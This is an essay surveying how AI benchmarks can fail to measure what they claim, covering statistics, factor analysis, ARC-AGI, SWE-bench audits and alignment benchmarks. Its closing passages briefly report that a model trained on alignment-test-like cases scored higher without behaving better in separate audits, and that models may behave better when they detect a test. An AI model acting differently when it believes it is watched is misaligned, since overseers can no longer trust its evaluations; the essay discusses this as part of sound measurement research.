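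Even with better-chosen tasks, a fixed set of sentences can't show how a model would handle facts that none of them involve. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, so someone who knows English grammar can use it in any English text. But understanding a text also takes knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. In January 2021, Microsoft nonetheless described its superhuman SuperGLUE score as "an important milestone toward general AI".

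Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks. They would study broader abilities with other methods, such as systematic test suites, error analysis, and experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

A defender of general benchmarks can reply that exams for people are finite too. A history exam has a few questions about a subject with no clear limits, and we still learn something from the mark. The statistics support this reply. If a model would get a share *p* of all possible questions right, and a benchmark draws *n* of them at random, the standard error of its score is

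$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of possible questions. With 1,000 questions and *p* = 0.8, the score will usually be within 2.5 points of the true value, even if there are infinitely many possible questions. So the fact that a benchmark is finite is not in itself a good objection to it.

However, the formula assumes that somebody has defined the full set of questions and how often each kind occurs. Let *a*<sub>j</sub> be a model's success rate on tasks of kind *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> the share of such tasks in the whole domain. Its overall ability is then

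$$A = \sum_j w_j a_j$$

Suppose a model solves 90% of logic puzzles and 40% of planning problems. It scores 80% on a benchmark with four puzzles for every planning problem, and 50% on one with the opposite mix. One can observe the right mix for a particular job, but nothing determines it for "reasoning" in general, so this version of Raji and colleagues' argument still holds despite the reply. I know of no way around this except to choose a mix and defend the choice.

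The same exam mark can support a weaker conclusion about a language model than about a student. The American mathematics exam AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A student who solves them can usually solve versions with larger numbers too, given time, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have often struggled with larger numbers.

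### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, agree that people draw far too much from narrow tests, but they think a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a smaller claim. To judge a claim, they first ask whether it is about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook), or about a *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask how far the claim is from what the benchmark measured.

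Their worked example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. Each claim in the table needs the evidence in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | The questions cover the three subjects, and accuracy holds up on other such questions |
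| It can answer graduate-level science questions in general | GPQA scores predict results on other tests, such as real graduate exams |
| It has a general ability to reason | Scores agree with other tests of reasoning, differ from tests of memory, and reflect the various parts of reasoning |

The first claim is fairly well supported, because experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. The second lacks evidence, since the paper that introduced GPQA didn't compare its scores with real exams. The third has almost no support, and it would also need what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. Psychologists have proposed such networks for human intelligence, but there is no agreed one for AI.

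A benchmark can support sound predictions without a theory of the ability it tests. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on university algebra exams, researchers can use them for that purpose without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. Salaudeen and colleagues also want stronger evidence for claims that could do more harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical emergencies needs much more support than one about puzzle games.

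This is a good answer to anyone who would discard GPQA, but giving it means conceding most of what Raji and colleagues wanted. Present evidence doesn't support the broad claim, only claims about well-defined tasks. Whether further evidence could ever support a broad claim is still disputed. Salaudeen and colleagues think repeated testing by many groups could provide it.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

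Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers provide such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same 21 questions about each paper.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Reasoning, among the most common subjects, accounted for 18.5% of the benchmarks, and alignment for 8.1%.

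The sampling was often weak as well. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any items sampled at random from a defined set, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The 53.4% includes weak arguments as well as strong ones. The experts also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, some of which are very influential.

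Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. *Define the phenomenon.* State what the definition excludes, and score its parts separately.
2. *Measure only that phenomenon.* If answers must be in a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. *Build a representative dataset.* Sample from a defined set of tasks, and include variations that are known to trip up language models, such as rewordings.
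4. *Acknowledge the limits of reused data.* Explain what changed and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. *Prepare for contamination*, the leaking of test items into training data. Check for it, and keep some items private.
6. *Use statistics to compare models.* Report the uncertainty of each score and justify the number of items.
7. *Analyse the errors.* Find out whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason.
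8. *Justify the benchmark's validity.* Explain each step from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of school maths. Its makers wrote new problems and reported variation between runs, but they did not analyse errors or keep any items private. Models later did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that some models had been trained on the originals. The makers also described GSM8K as useful for studying "informal reasoning", but Bean and colleagues find it less clear that a test of school maths measures reasoning.

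Most of this is ordinary good practice, as four of the review's authors, including Bean and Hafner, acknowledge in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article for a general audience. They attribute the gaps partly to how quickly the field has changed. Ten years ago, benchmarks mostly tested well-defined abilities such as reading handwritten digits, while many now try to test "reasoning" or "harmlessness".

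### Looking for abilities in the pattern of scores

If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists use this idea to look for abilities that they can't observe directly, and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. The usual tool is a *latent factor model*:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores on *p* tests, and *f* is a shorter list of that model's levels on *k* hidden factors. *L* is a table of *loadings*, which measure how strongly each factor affects each test, and *e* is error specific to each test. Researchers collect *x* for many models, choose *k*, and compute the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the tests.

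With a single factor, standardised scores and unrelated errors, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is simply the product of their loadings:

$$\operatorname{corr}(x_i,x_j)=L_iL_j$$

Two maths tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. A correlation this high is convergent evidence that they measure something in common. But if both also correlate at 0.7 with a history quiz, there is no discriminant evidence, and the common factor could just as well be general test-taking ability. To support the claim of a separate mathematical ability, the maths tests would have to correlate clearly more with each other than with the quiz.

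*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) fitted factor models to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks, which ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Scores on nearly all the tasks rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.64. In the standard version of the analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance.

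An earlier study found a similar factor and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it mainly reflects the models' size, measured by number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Size accounted for about 47% of the variation in the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell to 0.48.

This is good evidence that size contributes to the factor, but not that the factor reflects only size. About half of its variation had other sources, and larger models may do better because they are more able. Similarly, a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary even though children's scores rise with age.

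Kearns then built a model in which size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve, since no score can go below 0% or above 100%. This model had two large factors instead of one dominant one, and they explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A third explained 14% and affected much the same tasks as the second factor in the standard version. However, almost the same pattern appeared when Kearns kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, so the number of large factors seems to depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on whether the analysis includes size. Kearns's model also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

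Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group) analyses single questions, not total scores. It uses *item response theory*, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the question as well as on whoever answers it. A common form with two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-b)}}$$

A larger *b* means a harder question. The values *a*₁ and *a*₂ show how sharply the question separates models that are strong in each ability from those that are weak in it. Ai2 fitted its statistical model to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method found two main dimensions without any information about what the benchmarks were for, and Ai2 found the same two when it repeated the analysis.

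Ai2 calls these dimensions "safety" and "general reasoning", names people chose by looking at which benchmarks went with each dimension. This is reasonable, but the result partly reflects Ai2's choice of benchmarks, since six of the 16 were reasoning tests and the other ten came from a safety suite. A different set could have produced different dimensions.

There is also a mathematical reason why a factor cannot name itself. For any invertible table of numbers *R*,

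$$Lf=(LR)(R^{-1}f)$$

The loadings *LR* and the factors *R*⁻¹*f* therefore reproduce the scores exactly as well as the original ones do. For instance, one researcher might describe models by their "maths" and "language" abilities, another by their "overall ability" and "preference for maths over language", and both descriptions would fit equally well. Choosing between them requires a theory or an experiment, such as training a model only on maths and seeing which scores change. Factor analysis can show that a set of tests has something in common, which is an improvement on a single score, but it can't show that the common element is reasoning.

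### Commonsense and the Winograd schemas

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that seemed very hard to pass by trickery. The test uses *Winograd schemas*, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which object is meant, so a reader seems to need knowledge about objects and containers.

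The pairs also guard against simple shortcuts. A system that always prefers "trophy" will get exactly one sentence in each pair right, or 50% overall. A system that gets 90% of the sentences right must have gotten both sentences right in at least 80% of the pairs, so such preferences can't explain its score.

At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best entry got only 58% right. By 2019, large language models fine-tuned on similar problems were scoring above 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), including two of the researchers who had developed the challenge with Levesque, accepted that machines had beaten it, but not that they had therefore mastered commonsense reasoning.

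Their conclusion seems right about those systems. Common sense includes planning, physical intuition and understanding what other people want, while the challenge tested only whether a system could work out what a pronoun refers to. This is a clear case of construct underrepresentation. But the 2023 paper is not evidence that current models lack common sense, because it mostly discusses much weaker models.

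### Abstract reasoning and ARC-AGI

In 2019, François Chollet, then at Google, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so every puzzle has a different rule and needs little specialist knowledge.

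Language models scored poorly on the benchmark for about five years. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. The difference in computation matters because Chollet's definition is about efficiency, which a percentage score alone doesn't measure.

A second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that required combining several rules. At least two human testers had solved each one. Leading reasoning models scored below 10% at first, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. The third version replaces the grids with small games in which the player has to discover the goal without instructions.

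Schlangen's test, in which a second dataset represents the same task differently, can be applied here. The early models that did well on the first version did badly on the second, so their scores were weak evidence of a general ability to find rules. The second version was also deliberately harder, which explains some of the drop. Later models did well on both, which is much better evidence, though it still concerns puzzles with coloured grids. Chollet had said that passing the first version would not amount to general intelligence, so it would be unfair to say that the organisers changed the test only because machines had passed it.

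### Software engineering and SWE-bench

Software engineering benchmarks use real work. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write a *patch*, a set of code changes that fixes it. The patch passes if it succeeds on hidden tests from the original fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

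Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released the 500 best in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability. Progress then slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

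They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. For example, one task described only one of the three problems fixed by the original repair, but its tests covered all three. The remaining faults were miscellaneous.

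The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. A model that failed only those tasks would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. Faulty tasks may therefore have made up most of the remaining room for improvement.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen some of the answers, since each could reproduce details of particular repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled a required setting from the project's release notes. Faulty tests lowered the scores while leaked answers raised them, so the size of either effect can't be determined from the total. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

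OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

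The top score of 80.3% means that models passed some of the broken tasks. If all of those tasks had rejected correct work, a model without inside knowledge of the tests could hardly have scored much above 70%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, and models may have guessed or remembered what the tests for others required.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

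Passing fair tests is only part of a software engineer's job. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models and decide whether they would accept each one into the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each patch.

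The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

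Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but others were for patches that broke something else or failed to solve the problem, even though they had passed every test. The Decoder's headline, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, leaves out the comparison with human patches, so the result looks worse for the models than it is.

The models had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code. The study gives strong evidence that SWE-bench scores overstated how many of these models' first-attempt patches maintainers would accept. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study can't show how large the gap is for current models.

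### What developers ask for

A benchmark with perfect tests and acceptable patches could still have a mix of tasks that doesn't match developers' work. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares SWE-Bench Pro with 4,782 real sessions in which developers used a coding agent in software made by JetBrains, the researchers' employer. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but they made up well under half of the messages in sessions with at least three messages from the developer. Developers also asked the agent to explain code, plan changes, review work and run programs, and often moved from one kind of request to another.

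The difference in mix limits what a buyer can infer from a score. Suppose features and fixes make up 45% of requests and a model succeeds on 80% of those. Its success rate over all requests could be anywhere from 36% to 91%, depending on how it handles the other 55%.

Slinko and colleagues also examined three public collections of coding sessions, and each had a different mix. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, so benchmark makers should say which users their benchmark represents. Raji and colleagues made a similar recommendation in 2021, and Slinko and colleagues add data on what a particular group of users does.

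One of their results is more favourable to existing benchmarks. They took 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and gave the instructions in several steps, as a real user might. This roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change how many tasks the four models solved. Each condition ran only three times, so the result only tentatively suggests that success on tasks given all at once may carry over to tasks explained gradually. The exact percentages for each type of developer message are also uncertain, because language models did the sorting, and three such models agreed on 76.1% of the labels.

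These faults don't mean that AI is bad at programming. Coding agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These times are approximate because three AI models estimated them, but the project had accepted all of the changes, which METR's study suggests is a harder standard than passing tests.

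Software engineering benchmarks therefore became poor measures while the ability they were meant to measure kept improving. A single score still can't represent the whole job, but tests, maintainers' decisions and records of real work each cover a different part of it, so together they support a broader claim than any one of them alone.

### Alignment as a construct

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Alignment is at least as broad as reasoning and harder to define. Bean and colleagues cite "harmlessness" as a typical contested term in alignment benchmarks.

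The safety benchmark BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but in Ai2's analysis, its scores correlated much more strongly with general reasoning than with safety. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app, and a model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid assumptions about age. A low score may therefore partly mean that a model misunderstood the questions.

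WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, and treats not providing it as the desired result. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to score worse. A model that knew no biology would do well on the biology part of the test, so a good score there is useful evidence that a model can't help an attacker, but misleading as evidence that it chooses not to.

One benchmark can also combine different abilities. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Ai2 found that the harmful requests were more closely related to safety and the harmless ones to general reasoning, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

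Training can also make an alignment score misleading. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training a model on cases like those in an alignment test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The model had learned to behave well in one kind of situation, and the score no longer indicated how it would behave in others. This is a failure of convergent evidence. Without audits that differed from the training cases, the researchers would have seen only the higher score, and the model would have appeared safer.

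A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.
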